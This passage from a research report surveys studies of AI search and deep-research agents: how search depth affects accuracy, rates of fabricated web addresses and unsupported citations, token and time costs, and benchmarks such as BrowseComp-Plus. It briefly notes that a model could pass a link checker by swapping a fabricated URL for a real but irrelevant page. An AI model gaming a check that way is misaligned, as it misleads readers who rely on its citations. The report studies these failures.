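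These results look more like diminishing returns than damage. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) estimates how much accuracy agents could keep under a lower limit, by counting how many of their successful runs had already found the key evidence by then. A limit of 20 searches would keep up to 86 to 92 percent of their accuracy, and a limit of 40 would keep at least 97 percent. (The estimates are upper bounds, because an agent that has found the evidence may still answer wrongly.)

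Comparisons between systems suggest that more searching is better. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, gave 12 models the same tools and 203 questions from everyday life and work. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per question and scored 63.4 percent, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1 percent. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between steps and score was 0.76. *SciExplore* (2026) reports the same pattern for scientific questions and concludes that frequent searching is crucial. Wang and colleagues are rightly more cautious, since a stronger model may both search more and write better.

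*LifeSearch* and *Cited but Not Verified* don't necessarily conflict. *LifeSearch* sets about 20 requirements per question and scores how many a report meets. A longer search can help an agent meet more of them even as a smaller share of its citations is accurate.

Turning search off gives a cleaner comparison. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 prompts from real users. When a model chose to search, they reran the prompt on the same model without search. A model judge rated the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

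| Model | Prompts searched, out of 1,000 | Rating without search | Rating with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Searching helped three of the models and slightly hurt Claude, which searched the most. Searching too readily may not explain Claude's decline, since Grok searched almost as often and improved by half a point.

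*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching generally improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Tests with only answerable questions don't detect this drawback. Unnecessary searching was more pronounced in deep-research systems, and noisy search results made it worse.

### Fabricated web addresses

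Companies often sell both an ordinary search mode and a deep-research agent. Comparing the two is another way to study the effect of more searching, although they differ in much more than the number of searches. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the web addresses in each product's answers had ever existed.

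Their program requests each address. If it gets an error or no connection, it looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy means the page was real and has since gone offline. If there is no copy, the program counts the address as fabricated. It doesn't count pages that refuse access, because publishers often block automated visitors.

The test can wrongly count a real page as fabricated if the page disappeared before anyone archived it, or if it had a temporary address that worked when the agent used it. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they exclude so many ambiguous cases, but these errors raise the rates.

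In one study, two deep-research agents fabricated 10.7 percent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 percent for eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent fabricated 13.3 percent and OpenAI's 3.5 percent. The combined rate is closer to Gemini's because its agent cited about 113 addresses per question and supplied 73 percent of the total. A typical Gemini report contained roughly 15 fabricated addresses, and a typical OpenAI report contained one or two.

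Comparing each agent with its own company's search models makes the pattern even less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search fabricated 4.8 percent of addresses, far less than its deep-research version. OpenAI's four search models fabricated between 5.4 and 8.8 percent, all more than its deep-research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they had no access to its design. They also excluded other systems, including NVIDIA's AI-Q, because every address in those systems' data appeared fabricated, which they took as a sign that the data didn't come from real web searches.

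Fabricated addresses are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues turned their test into a tool called urlhealth, which labels an address as live, dead, probably fabricated or unknown. A model can call it while writing, replace the bad links and test again. On 435 expert-written questions, the tool reduced the share of broken addresses from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

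A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. Even with the stronger models, the tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses. Rao and colleagues tested it only with ordinary search, so its effect on deep-research agents is unknown. The tool also doesn't check whether a page supports the claim, so a model could pass the check by replacing a fabricated link with a real but irrelevant page.

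### Search mode against deep-research mode

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested whether the sources listed by public search and deep-research products support the statements in their answers. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to the products through their websites. A model judge then compared every statement in each answer with every source listed for it, making about 80,000 comparisons. A relevant statement counts as unsupported if none of those sources backs it, so this measure doesn't penalise a statement for citing the wrong source on the list.

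They also measured overconfidence on 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as overconfident if it presented only one side and used very confident language.

| Product | Unsupported: search | Unsupported: deep | Overconfident: search | Overconfident: deep | Sources listed: search | Sources listed: deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
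| You.com | 30.8% | 74.6% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.5 | 57.2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.1% | 90.2% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 97.5% | 81.6% | 5.6% | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 12.5% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 13.5 | 18.3 |

Unsupported statements were far more common in deep mode than in search mode for three products, but far less common for GPT-5. In Gemini's deep mode, which had no search counterpart in the study, 53.6 percent of statements were unsupported. The number of sources doesn't explain these differences. Copilot's deep mode listed slightly fewer sources than its search mode, and GPT-5's deep mode listed more than Copilot's or Perplexity's yet had the lowest rate of unsupported statements.

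However, the figures for unsupported statements that suggest GPT-5 improved may actually be shares of irrelevant statements. For both of its modes, the published shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100 percent (87.5 and 12.5 in deep mode, 41.1 and 58.9 in search mode). The study's definitions give no reason for this, since the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of the relevant ones. Citation accuracy, a separate measure, still favours deep mode, at 79.1 percent compared with 31.4 percent in search mode.

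Copilot and Perplexity were much less overconfident in their deep modes, but mostly because those modes used more cautious language. Copilot's deep mode was never overconfident, yet 94.8 percent of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

Small differences in these figures mean little, because the judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human labels and about 15 percent of pages were unreadable. A statement that relied on an unreadable page would count as unsupported.

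### Depth and design

OpenAI's deep-research products did better than its search products in both comparisons, which would be unexpected if searching more were harmful in itself. However, Gemini's agent fabricated more addresses, and three other deep modes left more statements unsupported. System design is a more likely reason for these differences than the amount of searching, but the comparisons can't show which part of the design matters, because the underlying models, instructions and report lengths also differ.

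*Cited but Not Verified* avoids some of these problems by keeping the model the same, which makes it the best evidence that depth matters. With higher tool-call limits, two agents wrote reports in which a smaller share of citations passed a strict check. This doesn't show that the agents understood their sources less well or would have written better reports if they had stopped at two tool calls.

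Instructions can also change how a model handles evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. GPT-5.4's score fell to 17 percent in the depth experiment, but here 98.3 percent of its 536 claims had a quotation that passed the word-for-word check. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim. But a program can check the quotation automatically, and a reader can immediately see what the claim is based on.

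Nobody appears to have repeated the depth experiment with the models of late 2026. The closest studies did not vary how much a given model could search. *LifeSearch* includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6.

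## What repeated searching costs in tokens, money and time

Extra searching makes a report more expensive, whether or not it improves accuracy, and the cost grows faster than the number of searches. A language model retains nothing between calls, so a simple agent has to resend its whole history at every step, including the question, its plans and every page it has retrieved. Providers charge by the token, so they charge for the same page each time the agent resends it.

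### How rereading adds up

Suppose the instructions and question take up *s* tokens and each round adds *r* tokens of search results and notes. The model reads *s* tokens in round 1, *s* + *r* in round 2 and *s* + 2*r* in round 3. Over *N* rounds, the total is:

input tokens = *Ns* + *rN*(*N* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of *N*, so doubling the number of rounds in a long search roughly quadruples the input. If *s* is 2,000 and *r* is 5,000, the model reads 245,000 tokens over 10 rounds and about 4 million over 40, which is about 16 times as much for four times as many rounds. Those 4 million tokens include only 197,000 tokens of distinct text, which the model reads about 20 times on average.

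Providers soften this with caching. They store the processed form of a text and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input for the example would cost:

| Rounds | Tokens read | Different tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
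| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 245,000 | 47,000 | $0.31 | $0.08 |
| 20 | 990,000 | 97,000 | $1.24 | $0.23 |
| 40 | 3,980,000 | 197,000 | $4.98 | $0.72 |

Caching cuts the bill for 40 rounds by 86 percent, but the cost still triples between 20 and 40 rounds because the small charges for rereading add up. An agent can also easily lose the discount by deleting an old page or rewriting its notes, since everything after the change is charged at full price again.

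Measured costs follow the same pattern. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, ran their agent SLIM on 300 BrowseComp puzzles with different limits on tool calls, using OpenAI's o3 model:

| Limit on tool calls | Calls made | Cost per question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6 | $0.07 | 22.0% |
| 25 | 21.5 | $0.21 | 33.0% |
| 50 | 36.7 | $0.56 | 44.7% |
| 100 | 47.3 | $1.06 | 53.7% |
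| 150 | 75.9 | $1.25 | 56.0% |

The average cost of a call rose from 0.7 to 1.5 cents as the limit increased from 10 to 50. Each extra percentage point of accuracy cost 1.3 cents between the limits of 10 and 25, and 8.2 cents between 100 and 150. Yen and colleagues leave cached tokens out of their costs, so real bills would be somewhat higher.

### Why the waiting adds up too

In a sequential loop, the model writes a query, waits for the results, reads them and writes the next query. If each model step takes 10 seconds and each search takes 3, a run with 12 searches and a final answer takes 166 seconds, with 130 spent on the 13 model steps and 36 on the searches.

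If the agent requests three searches at a time, it needs only four search steps and one step to answer. The searches in each group run in parallel, so the whole run takes about 62 seconds. The agent also resends its history less often, so with the same *s* and *r* as before, it reads 160,000 tokens instead of 416,000.

The drawback is that searches in the same group can't use each other's results. An agent working on the Port Ellery question could look up diesel traffic and asthma admissions together, but it would need the zone's opening date before it could search for admissions in the two years that followed.

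### What one question costs

*DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured costs on particularly demanding tasks. Each of its 220 questions requires a table as the answer, with 414 cells on average. One example is to find the ten Chinese electric-car makers whose sales grew fastest in a given month, and the price and range of each maker's three best-selling new models.

The most expensive agent listed, OWL on GPT-5, used 1.8 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens per question, at a cost of about $2.75. Unstable connections and failed tool calls often forced agents to retry, which raised OWL's average cost above $6.80, about two and a half times the cost of a run without retries.

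The $2.75 is exactly what those tokens cost at GPT-5's launch price with no caching discount. By the formula above, 1.8 million tokens corresponds to about 27 rounds. If OWL had resent an unchanged history and received the discount on every reread, the same run would have cost about $0.88, more than half of it for output.

The other six combinations of agent and model cost between $0.20 and $2.14 per question, but these figures are rough. Two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical token counts but different costs, $0.20 and $0.49. Smolagents with Claude Sonnet 4 reportedly costs $2.14, three times what its listed tokens should cost. The costs may include page summaries that the token counts leave out.

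The best agent, WebSailor with Claude Sonnet 4, cost $1.40 per question and got the whole table right only 2.39 percent of the time, or about $59 per correct table. It scored 32.9 out of 100 on individual cells, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.1 without searching. However, Lan and colleagues scored only whether the cells were right. An answer from memory gives the reader no evidence to check, and that evidence is a large part of the reason to search when writing a cited report.

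In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. People ask research agents different things than they ask in a chat, so these multiples don't show how many more tokens an agent would use to answer the same question. Anthropic also reported that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in its agents' BrowseComp scores, and concluded that multi-agent systems make economic sense only for valuable tasks.

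### Expensive agents and cheap ones

A high price doesn't guarantee good citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) compares its own small open model with commercial and open systems on questions about scientific literature. It takes costs from actual bills for commercial systems and from list prices on 23 November 2025 for open models.

| System | Cost per question | Tool calls | Citation precision | Citation recall |
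| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Deep Research | $1.80 | Not reported | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, with Claude Sonnet | $1.30 | 1.0 | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | $0.29 | Not reported | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | $0.13 | 8.5 | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | $0.032 | 23.0 | No citations | No citations |
| DR Tulu-8B | $0.0019 | 4.3 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

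DR Tulu cost almost a thousand times less than OpenAI's agent, and the sources it cited supported a larger share of its claims. It had an advantage on this test because Shao and colleagues trained it to write cited answers and took some of their training questions from a similar collection of scientific queries. Its paper search was also free.

The comparison also understates what the open models cost, because Shao and colleagues count each of their tokens once and don't charge for rereading. Including that charge might triple the bill for DR Tulu, which makes about four calls, but it would still be hundreds of times cheaper than OpenAI's agent. The correction would be much larger for Tongyi DeepResearch, which makes 23 calls.

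Ai2 ScholarQA made one tool call per question and still cost $1.30. The model's price and the amount of text it reads and writes can affect the cost more than the number of searches does.

Shao and colleagues also ran DR Tulu with limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 tool calls on four sets of questions that need long answers. Scores generally stopped improving at about five calls, with occasional gains up to ten. This may reflect DR Tulu's training more than research in general. In training, it could make at most five calls and usually made three or four, so a limit of 15 would rarely have affected it. The scores mostly measured answer quality, and only one of the four sets also counted citation precision and recall.

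### Minutes per report

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) timed systems that wrote reference chapters on tumours and compared the chapters with the World Health Organization's own. The times in the table are averages over five chapters, and the other figures cover all 50.

| System | Type | Seconds | Reference claims covered | Cited claims that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
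| Baichuan-M2-Plus | Medical model with search | 35 | 33.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Model with search | 39 | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Model with search | 109 | 35.3% | 69.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Deep-research agent | 116 | 18.9% | 47.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Deep-research agent | 192 | 44.7% | 85.7% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Deep-research agent | 362 | 44.4% | 90.8% |

The two slowest agents covered about ten percentage points more of the reference claims than the models with search, which helps someone who needs a complete chapter and can wait six minutes. The longer wait didn't guarantee better citations, since Baichuan-M2-Plus was the fastest of these systems and had the highest pass rate.

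Baichuan-M2-Plus seems to retrieve a large amount of text and read it all at once instead of searching in a loop, since its prompt averaged 110,000 tokens. By the formula above, a loop that gathered the same amount 5,000 tokens at a time would read about 1.2 million tokens in total. The model's results are only suggestive evidence for this approach, because its medical training could also explain them.

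The citation check may be lenient. Liu and colleagues describe it in one place as testing whether the source and the claim share a specific topic, but their instructions to the model judge require evidence for the claim itself. The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of medical experts on 200 examples (kappa 0.79).

Their cost estimates are less useful than their times. They put o4-mini Deep Research at $0.07 per chapter, based on 700 input tokens and 15,300 output tokens. That is the ordinary o4-mini price for the user's request and the finished text, so it can't include the pages the agent read, which are the main expense in a long search. The date they give for their prices, April 2025, is probably wrong, because GPT-5.2 didn't exist then. The two top-scoring agents, both versions of MiroThinker, have no published times or costs.

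### Why falling prices leave the multiple in place

All these prices are already out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, OpenAI's $1.80 answer would cost about 14 cents a year later.

However, cheaper tokens reduce the cost of short and long searches by the same proportion. A 40-round search that reads 16 times as much as a 10-round search will still do so when each token costs a thirteenth of its old price. The ratio falls only if agents need fewer rounds or resend less text. The absolute cost may become too small to worry about, but lower prices don't shorten the wait.

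### Sending the model less text

Keeping the agent's history short is the most direct way to save tokens, money and time. It also avoids the history outgrowing what the agent can handle, a failure that Lan and colleagues found in about a quarter of cases.

SLIM does this in three ways. Its searches return only titles, URLs and snippets. When the model opens a page, it receives only the passage that best matches its query. After every 50 turns, a summary replaces the whole history. Yen and colleagues compared SLIM with Search-o1, an agent that downloads every result of every search and has a model summarise them all.

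With o3, the agents SLIM and Search-o1 scored 56.0 and 55.7 percent on BrowseComp at their highest limits. SLIM cost $1.25 per question and made 76 tool calls, while Search-o1 cost $2.47 and made 457. With Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of 50, both scored 10.0 percent, but SLIM cost $0.16 and Search-o1 cost $0.82.

The saving was smaller when Yen and colleagues ran each system three times and gave Search-o1 a lower limit. SLIM then averaged 53.0 percent at $1.12, and Search-o1 averaged 49.3 percent at $1.24. SLIM used slightly more tokens than Search-o1, 548,000 against 500,000, but it made only 51 tool calls to Search-o1's 299, so its searches and downloads cost much less.

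The choice of passage also affects cost. In a smaller test with o4-mini, SLIM cost $1.33 per question. When its page reader returned the opening of each page instead of the best-matching passage, the cost rose to $2.10 and accuracy didn't improve.

Summaries and caching each save less when they are used together. Without caching, replacing the history in the 40-round example with a 3,000-token summary after every 10 rounds would cut the cost by about two thirds. With caching, it would save only about a third, because the model has to write each summary and then read it at full price. A summary can also drop the qualification that a conclusion depends on.

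Yen and colleagues tested for unsupported claims, which few studies of cost do. They split the agents' explanations for wrong answers into atomic claims and looked for each one in the text the agent had retrieved. On average, 19.0 percent of SLIM's claims had no support, compared with 46.8 percent for Search-o1 and 96.2 percent for Hugging Face's Open Deep Research.

These rates cover only wrong answers and exclude questions the agent declined to answer. SLIM declined 28 percent of all questions and Search-o1 only 4 percent. That left SLIM with wrong answers to about 16 percent of questions and Search-o1 with 47 percent. Declining is better than inventing, but SLIM may have declined the questions on which it would have invented the most, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter history.

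It also provides little evidence about logical hallucination. The retrieved text contained the right answer to about 70 percent of the questions SLIM failed, so shorter histories evidently didn't ensure that the model recognised it.

### Running several searches per step

*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) tested parallel tool calls by instructing GPT-5 to make at least three at every step. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the average cost fell from $1.03 to $0.66 and the average time from about 25 minutes to 15. Accuracy was 66 percent with single calls and 68 percent with parallel ones, a difference of two questions that could easily be chance.

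Parallel calling saved money because the agent reasoned and resent the history less often, even though it probably searched more. In runs with the same limit of 100 steps, the average fell from about 46 steps to 24, but 24 steps with three calls each make about 70 calls. Larger groups of calls didn't help, as accuracy under the same limit was 60 percent with five calls per step and 63 percent with eight.

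The benefit depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 78 steps to about 53 with almost the same accuracy. A Qwen3 model rose from about 19 steps to 52, and its accuracy improved only from 8 to 11 percent.

Lin and colleagues scored only correct answers, but one of their examples involves a fabrication. Two agents were looking for Virginia Tech's tuition fees in a PDF that the page reader couldn't open. The model that summarises pages made up an answer from the empty text. The agent making single calls accepted it. The agent making parallel calls had requested the same information several times and received different made-up answers, so it rejected them all and searched again. Repeated requests can expose random errors, but not an error that is the same each time.

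A program can save more tokens than parallel calls. The model writes short code that runs many searches, filters the results and returns only the selected lines. The rest never enters the history, so the agent doesn't reread it. For Port Ellery, such a program could fetch asthma admissions for 30 cities and return one line for each. The agent would then need few tokens to test whether admissions also fell in cities without a zone.

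Anthropic reported in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) that this method reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal knowledge-retrieval test rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. These results cover correct answers but not unsupported claims. This omission matters because if a filter kept a hospital's figures but discarded the footnotes, the model would not see that the figures were provisional.

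### Less reasoning

Models charge for their reasoning as output, which cost eight times as much per token as input when GPT-5 came out. Cutting it can therefore save a good deal. The *MedProbeBench* results include two models that Liu and colleagues ran with and without extended thinking, both with search:

| Model | Seconds | Cost | Reference claims covered | Cited claims that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
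| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | $0.10 | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 73 | $0.15 | 31.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | $0.002 | 31.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 41 | $0.002 | 30.5% | 61.1% |

Both models had better citations with less reasoning, and this test did check the claims against their sources. Only Claude also became cheaper and faster. The differences are modest, and each system wrote each chapter only once.

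The result also conflicts with the chemistry experiment described earlier, in which step-by-step reasoning made answers considerably more accurate. The difference may come from the tasks, since a chain of chemical facts has to be worked out, while much of a reference chapter consists of facts to look up. Neither experiment varied how much a deep-research agent reasons between searches, so it is probably safest to reduce reasoning when choosing the next query and keep it for the conclusions.

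### The cost of checking afterwards

Paying a person to check a report can cost far more than any of the searches above. If each claim takes two minutes, a report with 100 cited claims takes more than three hours to verify. A model can do the work for much less, but the price depends heavily on how it compares claims with sources.

Suppose the 100 claims cite 20 sources of 8,000 tokens each, with one source per claim. At GPT-5's launch price, the input would cost:

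| Method | Tokens read | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read each source once, with all the claims that cite it | 160,000 | $0.20 |
| Read the cited source again for each claim | 800,000 | $1.00 |
| Read all 20 sources for each claim | 16 million | $20.00, or $2.18 with caching |

Shao and colleagues use the first method, giving the judge a page and the list of claims that cite it. This is cheap and catches many misattributions and fabrications. But like the single-source checks described earlier, it can't properly test a conclusion that depends on two documents.

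The third method can test such conclusions, but even with caching it costs about as much as OWL's original research. A mixed method is much cheaper. If 10 of the 100 claims are conclusions, checking those against all the sources costs about $0.38 with caching, and using the first method for the other 90 brings the total to about $0.58. However, it is difficult to identify which claims are conclusions.

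Evaluators face the same costs. Liu and colleagues say that checking one chapter takes hundreds of operations to match claims, fetch sources and judge whether the sources support the claims. They therefore limited their benchmark to 50 chapters and, because evaluation is expensive, ran each system only once per chapter.

Most of these checks don't depend on one another, unlike the steps of a search, so they can run at the same time and add little to the wait. Repairing an unsupported conclusion takes longer, because the agent has to search again or weaken the claim, then recheck any sentence that relied on it.

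## Searching a fixed document collection instead of the open web

When an agent gets something wrong on the open web, it is often unclear whether its search or its reasoning failed, because nobody has a complete list of the pages that could have answered the question. A fixed collection removes much of this uncertainty. There is less evidence that it also reduces how much the agent searches. Commercial tools that search their own legal or scholarly databases show that an agent can cite a real, relevant document and still misstate what it says.

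### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

The original BrowseComp has 1,266 puzzles with short answers, but no record of which web pages support those answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a document collection built around the puzzles. The team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. It failed on 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page o3 cited. In some cases, o3 had made up the address.

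Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If not, they spent at least 20 minutes looking for better documents before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

A collection of only useful documents would make searching too easy, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and used the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents, which together support its clues, and 2.9 of these contain the answer.

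A fixed document collection lets researchers change either the search tool or the model while keeping the other the same. They can also skip the search and give the model all the evidence, in which case any wrong answer must come from reading or reasoning.

The separation is less clean when the agent does its own searching. To save money, the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5 percent of questions, no document has the answer in that opening, so an agent could retrieve the right document without seeing the answer. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent.

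### Weak and strong search tools

Chen and colleagues compared two main search tools. The weaker, BM25, is a standard formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the words in the query. The stronger, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, can also match documents that express the same idea in different words. Each cell in the table gives the BM25 result first, then the Qwen3-Embedding-8B result.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per question | Citation precision | Citation recall |
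| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 | 71.8% → 83.4% | 51.3% → 62.3% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 25.9 → 24.0 | 86.7% → 91.8% | 51.0% → 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 7.4 → 6.0 | 52.1% → 64.9% | 31.4% → 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 11.2 → 10.2 | 35.1% → 58.9% | 22.3% → 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 10.4 → 8.7 | 37.0% → 58.5% | 16.1% → 28.2% |

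The stronger tool improved every figure, but it reduced the number of searches by only 6 to 19 percent. Its main benefit was finding more of the evidence in each search.

The citation scores have a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. Precision is the share of cited documents that are on the evidence list, and recall is the share of the evidence list that the answer cites. Neither measures whether a document supports the sentence that cites it. Some of the improvement in these scores was almost automatic, because an agent that finds more evidence documents has more of them to cite.

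On the open web, Yen and colleagues' SLIM agent, also running on o3, answered 56.0 percent of a sample of the original puzzles with about 76 tool calls each. On BrowseComp-Plus, o3 answered 63.5 percent with 24 searches. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues had removed the questions they couldn't document and made sure the collection contained the evidence for the rest. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an ordinary archive replaced the web.

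### Supplying all the evidence

When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents at once, its accuracy rose to 93.5 percent. Annotators reviewed the 54 remaining wrong answers and confirmed that the documents were sufficient in each case, so Chen and colleagues attribute all 54 to faulty reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, improved from 10.4 percent with the stronger search tool to 83.3 percent with all the evidence. The documents for 50 questions were too long for it to read, which lowered its score.

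In the chemistry experiment described earlier, models got nearly a third of the answers wrong even when given all the evidence. The difference probably comes from the questions. Answers to BrowseComp puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Once a model has pages showing that one person matches every clue, it has little left to infer. Writing a research report often requires judging what several studies jointly establish, which a puzzle with a one-line answer doesn't test. The 6.5 percent error rate is therefore probably well below the rate of faulty inference in reports.

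### Reranking and effective token cost

Search tools usually return a few documents from the top of a long list, and the document an agent needs may be just below the cutoff. A reranker is a second model that reads more of the list and reorders it before the agent sees anything. *Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) tests whether this extra reading is a better use of computing power than having the agent reason for longer.

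The experiments used BrowseComp-Plus with the stronger search tool and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. For each search, the reranker read the top 10, 20 or 50 documents and passed the best five to the agent. The table shows some of the results with the larger model as both reranker and agent.

| Agent's reasoning effort | Documents reranked | Correct answers | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
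| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | None | 40.4% | 11.2 | 9 |
| Medium | 20 | 54.0% | 10.4 | 16 |
| Medium | 50 | 58.0% | 10.2 | 60 |
| High | None | 51.2% | 26.4 | 185 |
| High | 50 | 63.4% | 23.1 | 151 |

With medium effort and 20 reranked documents, the agent did slightly better than with high effort and no reranking, in less than a tenth of the time. (The times are the total running time divided by the number of questions, with many questions running in parallel, so a single user would wait longer.)

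To compare costs, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin define effective token cost:

effective token cost = new input + *α* × cached input + *β* × output

The weight *α* reflects the discount for cached tokens, which the model has already processed, and *β* reflects the higher cost of writing. The values tested range from 0.1 to 0.5 for *α* and from 3 to 7 for *β*. If an agent reads 100,000 new tokens and 400,000 cached ones, then writes 10,000, the raw total is 510,000 tokens. With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 5, the effective cost is 100,000 + 40,000 + 50,000, or 190,000 tokens.

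By this measure, medium reasoning with deeper reranking matched the accuracy of high reasoning with little or no reranking, at a lower cost. The measure doesn't account for tokens costing more on larger models, so comparisons across models need a further weight. The study scored only answers and retrieval, so it provides no evidence on whether reranking helps an agent draw sounder conclusions from what it reads.

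### Newer agents on fixed collections

Part of the gap between the weak and strong search tools came from poor BM25 settings. BM25 has one setting for how much repeated words count and another for how heavily to penalise long documents. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. When Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) adjusted both settings in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, an agent running on GPT-5.4 improved from 64 to 82 percent on a sample of 100 questions.

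On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 74.6 percent with the adjusted BM25, up from 73.0 percent with the stronger tool under the same judge. The cost per question fell from about 43 cents to 11 cents. Hsu and colleagues had chosen the settings using some of the benchmark's own questions, which may have raised the score a little. Their agent could also browse long lists of results and open documents, so the settings don't explain the whole improvement.

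With GPT-5.5, the agent reached 83.1 percent. Its searches returned 94.7 percent of the evidence documents, but this measure is generous because each search saved up to 1,000 documents. The agent averaged 13.5 searches per question, so the saved lists could cover up to 13 percent of the collection. It saw excerpts from 73.6 percent of the evidence documents and opened or cited only 58.9 percent, so some of its correct answers probably rested on partial evidence. That is harmless in a puzzle, but readers of a cited report need to see the evidence for every step.

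By November 2026, the benchmark was nearly solved. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, reached 94.9 percent with GPT-5.4. Their software searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet from each, and the agent can ask for the surrounding text. They also tested it on two larger collections with related questions:

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Relevant documents per question | Correct answers | Searches per question |
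| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 6.1 | 94.9% | 16.8 |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 1.7 | 51.3% | 41.7 |
| ClimbMix, a general web collection | 553 million | 57 | 117 | 68.4% | 27.2 |

The agent did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, even though ClimbMix is about 90 times larger, so size alone can't explain these results. Repetition is a likelier explanation, because many ClimbMix documents state the same facts and give an agent many chances to find each one, while a fact may appear in only one Wikipedia article. The questions also differ between the two collections, and with only 57 for ClimbMix, the agent's true score there could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 79 percent.

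The Wikipedia result is also evidence that an agent can need many searches even in a bounded collection. The agent still has to guess the right query, and here it needed about 42 attempts per question.

The software around the model greatly affects scores, even when the documents and model are the same. Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus with two other agent programs, and it scored 84.7 percent with one and 91.5 percent with the other. The larger gpt-oss model, at high effort and with the stronger search tool, scored 42.9 percent in the original study and 51.2 percent in the reranking study. Tevatron, a retrieval-software project, listed 57.0 percent for the same combination in its December 2025 leaderboard data. The number of searches also rose across these three results, from 18 to 26 to 42. A fixed collection removes one source of variation between studies, but their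 scores are comparable only if the agent programs and judges also match.

### Legal research tools

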